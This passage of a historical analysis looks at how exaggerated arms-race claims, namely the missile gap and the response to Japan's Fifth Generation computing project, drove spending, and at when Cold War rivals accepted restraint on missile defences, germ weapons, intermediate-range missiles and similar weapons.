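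The agencies' next major estimate, in February 1960, was lower but still far above the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had, which CIA analysts worked out later.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Army and Navy expected only about 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961. Each service's figure suited its budget, because a large Soviet force would justify more Air Force missiles and leave less money for soldiers and ships. But the analysts may have believed their own figures. The head of naval intelligence had refused for years to accept that the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb, so he may have made low estimates more out of contempt for Soviet science than to serve the Navy's interests. Even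 the lowest forecast was about 12 times too high.

Outside experts often saw only one side of this dispute. After 1958, analysts at RAND, which worked for the Air Force, got their estimates of Soviet missiles from that service. They tested their conclusions about a surprise attack by assuming that the Soviet Union had only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They thought this was cautious because they didn't know that other agencies were predicting 50, so their advice to officials could be sincere and careful but still badly wrong.

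### Why Eisenhower could not end the argument

Eisenhower doubted the missile gap from the start. He had asked Goodpaster to find out why the Soviet bombers forecast earlier had never appeared, and learned how much of that forecast was guesswork. He also had photographs from the U-2 spy plane, which had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956. When Symington complained to him in August 1958, Eisenhower replied that the senator's sources could not know everything that senior intelligence officials knew. He did not mention the U-2, which he was keeping secret from Congress.

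Secrecy explains only part of Eisenhower's failure to convince people, because the U-2 photographs did not settle how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Day's *Of myths and missiles* describes how Air Force analysts insisted that many missiles could be hidden in areas the U-2 had not covered. Officials admitted in a paper from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) the "unpleasant fact" that they did not know precisely how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which exposed the programme and ended the flights before they could provide an answer. Eisenhower had good reasons for his doubts, but he could not have proved that the missiles did not exist.

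Estimates from Eisenhower's own administration also undermined him. A senator who learned that the agencies expected at least 140 Soviet launchers by mid-1961 could reasonably conclude that the president was complacent. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, denied that there was a gap and explained that the agencies were now estimating what the Soviet Union would probably build rather than what it could build. The new method was better because critics had been comparing the most the Soviet Union might build with what the United States planned to build. But the change looked suspicious, and Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing that month by demanding to know why the "yardstick" had changed.

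The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and privately told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. Americans who wanted evidence of the gap could quote his boasts.

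John F. Kennedy used the claim of a missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. In an October television interview quoted by the Arms Control Association, he predicted that the Soviet Union would soon lead in missiles, which he called "very decisive weapons of war". According to Military Wiki, Dulles had briefed him in July on the agencies' differing estimates, so he probably knew that the Air Force's figures were disputed. The claim supported his broader charge that the Republicans had let America fall behind, but he could also have believed it, because even the CIA's lower estimates implied a Soviet lead in ICBMs.

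The CIA later played down its responsibility. Its 1968 *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, since the agencies neither published them nor compared them with American plans. It attributes the crisis to the shock of Soviet successes and the comparisons that others made in public. That argument is fair but incomplete, because those comparisons would have been much less alarming with accurate numbers.

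### What the satellites found and what America built

In August 1960 an American Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following January, Kennedy's new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined satellite pictures themselves and could not find the large launchers that the first Soviet ICBM needed. Gilpatric had firmly believed in the missile gap. In February McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs, but the White House said it had not reached a conclusion.

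That spring, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. Satellites photographed most of the suspected missile sites over the summer, and in September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true figure that summer was four. Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a gap, reported the new estimate's main finding in *The Washington Post*.

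The American build-up continued anyway. Within months of taking office, Kennedy won two additions to the defence budget that together raised it by more than 15 percent. The historian Christopher Preble argues that the administration kept the myth alive to justify this spending, according to a description of his book on AbeBooks. But the Berlin crisis in the summer of 1961 gave Kennedy another reason to ask for money, and he made both requests before the September estimate.

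The missile gap does less to explain what the United States went on to build. It deployed its first Minuteman missiles in late 1962, a year after officials learned there was no gap, and eventually had 1,000 of them. Officials could still defend the programme as insurance, since Penkovsky had also warned that the Soviet Union would have many missiles in time. In 1967 McNamara acknowledged that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By then the Air Force had the missiles and was not going to give them up just because the original estimate had been wrong.

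### Japan's Fifth Generation

Sputnik also led Eisenhower to create a Pentagon research agency in 1958. The agency, now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), became a leading funder of computer science. In the early 1980s, its officials made their own race argument.

In October 1981, Japan announced a national project to develop "Fifth Generation" computers for the 1990s (Warren, 1982, *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*). The machines were supposed to reason and understand ordinary language. Japanese companies had already taken much of the market for cars, televisions and memory chips, so many Americans took the plan seriously.

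In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to dominate AI, an American invention. A magazine text of the same name (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) opens with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu on knowledge as a source of power, and mentions that Japanese naval officers memorised his work in the Second World War. These references made a mostly commercial rivalry with an ally sound military.

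Feigenbaum took the same message to the House science committee, telling members that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". He suggested that DARPA, which had long funded his research, be part of the American response. The best account of what followed is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), which is based on agency records and interviews. Roland and Shiman report that other computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but Congress believed him.

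### How DARPA joined two threats

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought chips, computer design and AI were ready for rapid progress after years of tight budgets. In September 1982 he proposed spending roughly $650 million to $730 million over six years, and gave competition with Japan as the reason. His director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Congress would pay for general research and told him to name the weapons it would produce. In the next draft, in May 1983, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the main foreign threat.

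The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), appeared that October. It promised something to each of the armed services:

- **Army:** a driverless vehicle that could scout 50 kilometres across country and report what it found
- **Air Force:** an electronic assistant to help pilots with navigation, tactics and monitoring their aircraft
- **Navy:** a system that would assess enemy forces, suggest attacks and write battle plans

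DARPA expected to spend about $600 million on the first phase of the programme. Funding began at $50 million and rose to $95 million in the 1985 financial year, according to a news report by Schwartz. Pentagon officials told Congress to expect "wars by computer" that the side with better technology would win, according to the same report. Over ten years the programme cost about $1 billion on top of DARPA's existing computer research.

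The agency changed its emphasis to suit each audience. It told researchers first about the new money, then about Japan and lastly about the military uses. With the armed services it stressed weapons, and in Congress, competition with Japan was its most effective argument for the programme. The Soviet and Japanese threats reinforced each other, because if the armed forces needed intelligent machines to offset the Soviet advantage in numbers, a Japanese lead in AI was a military problem as well as a commercial one.

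### What Cooper believed

Cooper and Kahn had gone to see Japan's work for themselves, and came back convinced that it was far behind America's and on the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told the historians. He said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress, and had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for it. Officials rarely admit so openly to exaggerating a threat, and Cooper had little reason to invent a story that reflected badly on him.

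The weapons were also partly a way to sell the research. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that Kahn considered it something of a fool's errand to specify applications before the research was done. Cooper also knew the outcome was uncertain, but thought DARPA had to make such promises to get a bigger budget. Both men believed in the research itself.

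Other supporters were sincerely afraid of Japan. Michael Dertouzos, who directed a computer laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that when he heard about the Japanese plan he "got on the horn and started screaming" to company presidents. Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, was also worried, as was Anthony Battista, an influential aide to the House Armed Services Committee. In April 1983 Battista told Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat, reminded him of what had happened to the car industry, and urged DARPA to spend much more than the $50 million it had requested.

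Battista already thought Japan was dangerous, so Cooper only had to avoid contradicting him. Congress approved the programme that December, but it might have done so without the Japanese threat, since President Ronald Reagan was already expanding the defence budget and DARPA had a good reputation on Capitol Hill.

Some experts doubted the technical promises. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on one of IBM's most important computers, told a Pentagon advisory board that AI was less ready than DARPA claimed. He recommended supporting small, powerful computers, which commercial demand was already improving. But the board did not report until December 1984, a year after Congress approved the money.

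Neither country built the machines it had promised. Japan's project ended in the early 1990s with some working experimental computers but little commercial success, partly because ordinary computers had improved so quickly. Strategic Computing never achieved machine intelligence either. Its managers dropped the weaker parts and moved the stronger ones into a high-performance computing programme, where the goal was speed rather than intelligence.

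### What the two cases have in common

Both arguments drew too large a claim from a rival's real success. Sputnik proved that Soviet engineers could build a powerful rocket, but not that their factories could produce hundreds of missiles. Japan's success with memory chips showed that it could manufacture well, which is a different skill from inventing a machine that reasons. Only specialists could judge the larger claims drawn from these successes that everyone could see.

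In each case, an organisation also had plans for the money. The Air Force already wanted missiles before Sputnik, and Kahn wanted to expand computer research regardless of what Japan did. Both could offer Congress a programme while it was still alarmed, as the National Security Commission on AI did almost four decades after Kahn.

Congress could not easily check what it heard in either case, though for different reasons. Soviet territory was closed, and the president could not reveal his best evidence. Japan was open, and Cooper had visited it, but the people best able to correct the exaggeration in 1983 stood to benefit from it. Satellite photographs eventually settled how many missiles the Soviets had, but they could not show how close anyone was to machine intelligence.

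The opposition used the missile gap against a president who wanted to limit spending, and it became an election issue. Strategic Computing, by contrast, came from inside an administration that wanted to spend more, and it caused little partisan conflict. Race arguments can evidently succeed with or without the president's support. The consequences of error were also very different, because the United States spent far more on missiles than on Strategic Computing and could have used them to kill millions of people.

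### Can a mistaken race pay for useful work?

A defender of these programmes can argue that what the money bought mattered more than the threat. After Sputnik, the government funded new science education and student aid. Strategic Computing supported some of the early research on driverless vehicles and work on computers with many processors, which became central to scientific computing. Roland and Shiman credit it with "remarkable technological successes", although it failed to reach its main goal.

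War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, makes a military version of this defence. It argues that defence planners have to consider worst cases because reducing risk is central to their job, and its main example is the Gaither panel. The panel was right that bombers crowded onto a few bases were vulnerable, even though it feared far more Soviet missiles than existed. The Air Force responded by spreading its bombers out and keeping some in the air, which made a surprise attack less likely to succeed.

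But the Air Force resisted advice to put its bombers in hardened shelters, officially because of the cost. Kaplan believes the real reason was that shelters would have weakened the case for dispersing the bombers and keeping some airborne, which helped the Air Force justify buying more planes. If he is right, fear of Soviet missiles led to funding for the protection the Air Force wanted, which was not necessarily what would have protected the country best.

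The defence also depends on the useful work having needed a false alarm. Kahn had a reasonable case for computer research without invoking Japan, although Cooper may have been right that Congress would not have funded it so generously. Science education could also have been justified on its merits, but it had struggled to win federal money before Sputnik. This argument is much harder to make for the missiles, because a smaller Soviet force directly reduced the need for them.

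## When did earlier race framings give way to restraint?

Belief in the missile gap persisted despite evidence against it, but over the next three decades American and Soviet leaders gave up or limited several kinds of weapon they had once thought they needed. In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons on its own. The two countries agreed to restrict missile defences in 1972 and to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles in 1987. Scientists and other advocates had argued for restraint in each case, but leaders also had other reasons to act.

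### What McNamara told Kosygin

In the mid-1960s it seemed obvious that a defence against nuclear missiles would make a country safer. The Soviet Union was already building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted one too. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966) lists ABM defence among five major issues on which the Chiefs and Defence Secretary McNamara disagreed.

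McNamara argued that defences would feed the arms race. If one country could shoot down 100 of its rival's missiles, the rival would build at least 100 more to be sure of retaliating, and missiles cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Both countries would spend more without becoming safer. Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous, because a country might strike first and rely on its interceptors to stop the few missiles its rival had left.

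McNamara and President Lyndon Johnson put this case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, probably written in early 1968, summarises what they said. On the first morning Kosygin told Johnson that offensive weapons caused much more of the world's tension than defences did. Over lunch McNamara proposed limits on both. Kosygin said he would agree if they considered the whole arms race, offensive and defensive. That afternoon he said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defences. He kept objecting that the Americans wanted to limit only defences, though they repeatedly denied it. He also doubted that arms talks could achieve much while the Vietnam War continued.

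Kosygin had followed the argument, which he had discussed in London that February. The US State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes from the British record. Kosygin said he fully understood that defences led the other side to build more missiles, and agreed that they were costly. But he called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy", and objected to a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He also expected any money saved on defences to go into offensive weapons.

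His objection was partly moral, but it also suited Soviet interests. The United States still had nearly twice as many intercontinental missiles in 1967, so a freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind.

The setting did not help McNamara either. In a letter from Moscow that August (National Security Archive, 1967), the American ambassador reported a conversation with his Soviet counterpart, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin thought it was a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people, and said he had been much more convincing in private. Lunch had also ended before McNamara finished. Dobrynin added that opponents of an agreement could raise technical points that a diplomat could not answer. The ambassador took these opponents to be the Soviet military, and concluded that the Soviet government had been debating the subject at length.

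McNamara was losing the argument at home too. By early August he had drafted a speech announcing a small ABM system to protect against China, according to *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1967). He gave it in September. Johnson had feared that conservatives would punish him if he held off on deployment without a Soviet agreement.

### How Moscow came round

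Soviet leaders agreed in 1968 to hold talks. When the Americans proposed in April 1970 limiting each country to one or two ABM sites, the Soviets accepted at once.

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) gives much of the credit for the idea of arms control to an American epistemic community, or network of like-minded experts. Nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders depended on theories about how one might start. These theorists were close to power. A Harvard-MIT seminar around 1960 included Henry Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy and Walt Rostow, who all later advised presidents on national security.

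The case for limiting anti-ballistic missile systems reached Moscow partly through scientists. In 1964, American physicists told Soviet colleagues that these systems would not stop a determined attacker and would provoke an arms race, and proposed a treaty to limit them. Von Hippel (1989) reports in *Arms Control Physics* that two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government. Many of these contacts took place through the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957.

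Some Soviet evidence supports this account. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes a September 1972 draft report from Millionshchikov's papers that credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to the ABM Treaty and five other agreements. Millionshchikov had an interest in telling the Soviet Academy of Sciences that the Pugwash meetings had been worthwhile. But according to von Hippel (2013), a committee of Soviet scientists also wrote to American colleagues in the 1980s that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s. The letter is good evidence that the scientists changed their minds, but weaker evidence about the Politburo.

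Soviet leaders had at least three other reasons to accept limits:

- **Cost and technical doubt.** The Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002) reports that construction around Moscow slowed in 1968. By 1970 the system had only 64 of the 128 interceptors originally planned, although no treaty yet limited it.
- **Fear of American technology.** Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, describes ABM systems as the area of greatest Soviet concern in the talks. A treaty would stop the Americans from building a better system.
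- **Parity.** The Soviet Union was catching up in offensive missiles, so an agreement no longer threatened to leave it behind.

Technical doubt about missile defences is more a part of the scientists' account than an alternative to it, because half of the physicists' argument was that defences would not work. Parity and fear of American technology are stronger alternative explanations. They explain why Moscow accepted limits around 1970 after rejecting them in 1967, when Kosygin already understood the scientists' argument. The scientists probably made their leaders more willing to see limits on defence as sensible, but the leaders accepted them once it was safe and useful.

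### Why Washington signed

Some of the Americans who helped produce the ABM Treaty never accepted the case for it. Richard Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually allow a far better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, with 12 main sites. By then anger over Vietnam had grown into a wider revolt against military spending. That August the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie.

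*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) reports that Laird and Packard then concluded that Congress would not pay for the whole system, so they began to favour strict limits that would stop the Soviet Union from building what the United States could not. When the Senate later seemed ready to fund more sites, they wanted a treaty that gave America four sites for every Soviet one. Nixon settled for two each. Officials who considered defences dangerous got their limits, while Laird and Packard kept the right to continue research and a clause that allowed either country to withdraw, which the United States used in 2002.

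According to Cameron, Nixon told Congress that the agreements restrained a "wasteful and dangerous" arms race, while privately sharing many of the doubts of conservative critics. This discourse mirroring ran in the opposite direction from the kind Cerny and Truex found, since a hawk was borrowing the language of restraint.

### Nixon gives up germ weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. Military planners saw them as another way to attack an enemy's population or crops, and as a way to retaliate if the Soviet Union used them first.

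Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, visited the army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick in 1963 while working as a government consultant. He later recalled an officer telling him that germ weapons would be much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought their low cost was the best reason to get rid of germ weapons. Unlike Kosygin, who had called cheap killing immoral, he argued that it would help America's enemies. The United States was rich and already had nuclear weapons, so it had the most to lose if poor countries also learned how to kill on a huge scale.

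In April 1969 Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons, and the National Security Council ordered one the following month. Meselson sent papers on the subject to Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, whom he knew from Harvard. The president's outside science advisers also favoured ending the offensive biological programme. The State Department was sympathetic, but the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some offensive capability.

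The main military argument against germ weapons was that they acted slowly, depended on the weather and might start an epidemic that spread to friendly troops. They also seemed unnecessary as a deterrent. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president telling him, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce.

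American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect animals across a large area. Biological weapons were still of little use to a country that could already destroy its enemies in other ways, but the trials gave countries without nuclear weapons a reason to want them. Meselson's argument persuaded American officials because it was about their own country's position.

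Public pressure may have mattered too. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve agent trial. Critics were also attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon made his announcement ten days after one of the largest anti-war marches in American history.

But protest cannot easily explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons and kept the chemical stockpile. The sheep had died from a chemical weapon, and critics of the war were complaining about chemicals, so if moral disgust or protest had driven the decision, he should have given up chemical weapons first. Instead, he promised only not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals, and American forces went on using tear gas and herbicides. The generals saw a clear use for chemical weapons in retaliating in kind against Soviet forces in Europe.

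### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It banned the development and possession of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed, and then expanded its programme in secret. From the early 1970s Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which Meselson at first found plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team published evidence that the victims had lived or worked downwind of the laboratory.

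Some Soviet participants later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Nixon had publicly closed the American programme, but the convention gave Moscow no way to check what had happened since. Inspections might have reassured the Soviet Union as well as exposing its violations, but they would have been difficult because vaccine production can use much of the same equipment.

The United States complied with the treaty for two decades without knowing whether the Soviet Union was doing the same. It could take that risk because it had decided before the treaty that it was better off without these weapons, and it could still deter an attack with nuclear ones. A country that gives up something it values has much more to fear from a rival that cheats. The case is therefore weak evidence that rivals will accept such a loss without a way to verify each other's compliance.

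### What frightened Reagan?

Ronald Reagan began his presidency in 1981 with a large military build-up. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences. But in January 1984 he gave a speech about the American and Soviet peoples' common interest in avoiding war and reducing arms. In December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

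Many accounts of this change begin with *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath, which about 100 million Americans watched in November 1983. Reagan saw it in advance and wrote in his diary on 10 October that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". He took the film as support for his existing policy as well as a warning.

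In early November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units went on higher alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer spying for Britain, reported that Moscow had feared the exercise might hide a real attack. On 18 November Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. In his memoir he wrote that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders feared the United States, but he did not name the exercise.

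Historians disagree about how close the two countries came to war. A presidential advisory board judged in 1990 that American actions might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles has since argued that there was no real war scare, because Soviet leaders did not believe an attack was imminent. Some of the fullest intelligence about Soviet fears reached Washington only in 1984, after Reagan's January speech. Able Archer probably strengthened a concern Reagan already had.

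At about the same time, Carl Sagan and other scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter", so even a country that destroyed all its enemy's weapons might starve. Reagan repeated the idea in a newspaper interview in February 1985, comparing it with a volcanic eruption that had brought snow in summer. The following month the Pentagon told Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and SDI. Reagan and his officials accepted the warning but did not agree that it called for less military spending.

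Reagan had also said much of this before the autumn of 1983. He proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, said on the radio in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and met Dobrynin privately at the White House in February 1983. His horror of nuclear war predated the frightening events of that autumn, though they may have made him more eager to talk.

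The softer tone also had political causes. Cameron wrote in a 2020 essay that anti-nuclear protests in America and Western Europe contributed to the shift, and Reagan faced an election in 1984. By then the first new American missiles had arrived in Europe, and he told the country that it was in its strongest position in years to deal with Moscow. Bessent later made a similar argument for talking to China about AI.

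Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, questions whether American strategy changed much after 1983, when many historians see a turn from confrontation to engagement. Cameron argues that in the separate talks on long-range weapons, the administration used the vocabulary of stability to justify cutting the Soviet missiles it feared most, while leaving America's most advanced weapons largely free of limits. On this reading, the language of restraint served a competitive policy. This account could be true even if Reagan sincerely feared nuclear war, as his diary suggests, because he could have left the details to officials who wanted an advantage.

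### The larger change was in Moscow

The INF Treaty was close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981, so American views cannot explain why the two countries agreed on it six years later. Soviet leaders rejected the proposal and walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the new American missiles arrived in Europe. Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was much more willing to make concessions. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he offered deep cuts but insisted that the United States also limit SDI, and Reagan refused.

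Scientists had already suggested a way around this. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, told Soviet listeners that they had the problem backwards, because Americans would lose interest in SDI if both countries began to reduce their missiles. After Gorbachev released the physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, Sakharov argued that SDI would never produce militarily significant results, so the Soviet Union could safely agree to cuts without waiting for Reagan to give it up. According to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and Nuclear Reductions*, the Soviet leadership endorsed this view two weeks later.

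The claim that strategic defences would not work supported a treaty against them in 1972, but in 1987 it gave Moscow a reason to stop demanding such a treaty. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) finds that an international community of disarmament advocates had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on these defences in the 1980s.

Two weeks seems too short a time, however, for one speech to change a superpower's policy. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev was urging the same step that February, and both men had had months to think about it since the failure at Reykjavik. Gorbachev also said that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 had shown him what a nuclear war would mean. Sakharov may have lent a respected scientist's support to something Gorbachev already wanted to do.

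The main rival explanation is that the Soviet Union retreated because it could no longer afford to compete, a view that Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* attributes to several political scientists. Economic decline gave any Soviet leader a reason to save money, but it did not determine which weapons to cut or whether to accept American inspectors at Soviet bases. Gorbachev accepted inspections, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

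### Which arguments worked on security officials?

In each of these decisions, officials accepted restraint when they thought they would lose little by it, or would gain more from limiting their rival.

| Weapon | What officials expected to lose | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defences, 1972 | Systems that Congress would not fund and Moscow had slowed | Two sites each |
| Missiles with several warheads, 1972 | For the United States, a clear technical lead | No limit on warheads |
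| Biological weapons, 1969 | For the United States, little that nuclear weapons could not do | American renunciation |
| Chemical weapons, 1969 | A means of retaliating in kind | An American promise not to strike first |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Missiles each side could trade for the other's | Destruction, with inspections |

The second row shows that an argument officials endorsed for one weapon made little difference to another in the same negotiations. By 1972 the United States could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The strategist Thomas Schelling and others had warned against weapons that made a first strike more attractive, and these did, because a single missile might destroy several of the enemy's. The argument against missile defences was much the same. But the United States was ahead in multiple warheads and expected to have about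 3,200 of them by 1977, so it left them out of the agreement.

Fear of accidents persuaded the American and Soviet governments to communicate, but did much less to make them give up weapons. They improved their crisis hotline in 1971, and in September 1987 agreed to set up centres for exchanging notices about missile launches. These centres are a precedent for the AI incident channel of 2026.

Moral appeals rarely changed security officials' aims, but they did affect what officials could achieve. War-weary senators nearly defeated Safeguard, which led Laird and Packard to seek limits. Protesters gave Reagan and the NATO governments a political reason to keep negotiating. A moral argument that fails to persuade a defence minister may still persuade the voters and legislators on whom the minister's budget depends.

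### Landmines and blinding lasers

The ban on anti-personnel landmines looks like a clear exception. Campaigners showed the world children who had lost limbs, and 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. Most of those countries' armies had mines and knew how to use them.

Even this campaign relied partly on military arguments. In a 1996 military study, the International Committee of the Red Cross questioned whether mines had made much difference in past wars. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the 1991 Gulf War, told President Bill Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible as well as humane. The Pentagon still wanted mines to defend South Korea, and the United States did not sign the treaty. Russia and China did not sign it either.

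The treaty shows that a moral campaign can persuade governments that feel fairly safe. Support for the treaty was less durable where the danger returned. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave it, saying they might need mines to defend their borders.

Blinding lasers are a harder test, because the United States and China both accepted a ban. Human rights groups and the Red Cross argued that it was especially cruel to blind soldiers deliberately and for life. The Pentagon had been developing laser weapons that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. Governments still adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to cause permanent blindness in October 1995, before any army had used them widely.

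Disgust probably mattered more in the ban on blinding lasers than in any of the Cold War cases. But armies had many other ways to kill or disable soldiers, and American commanders had reason to worry that cheap lasers would blind their own pilots. The protocol also allowed lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even though these can injure eyes by accident.
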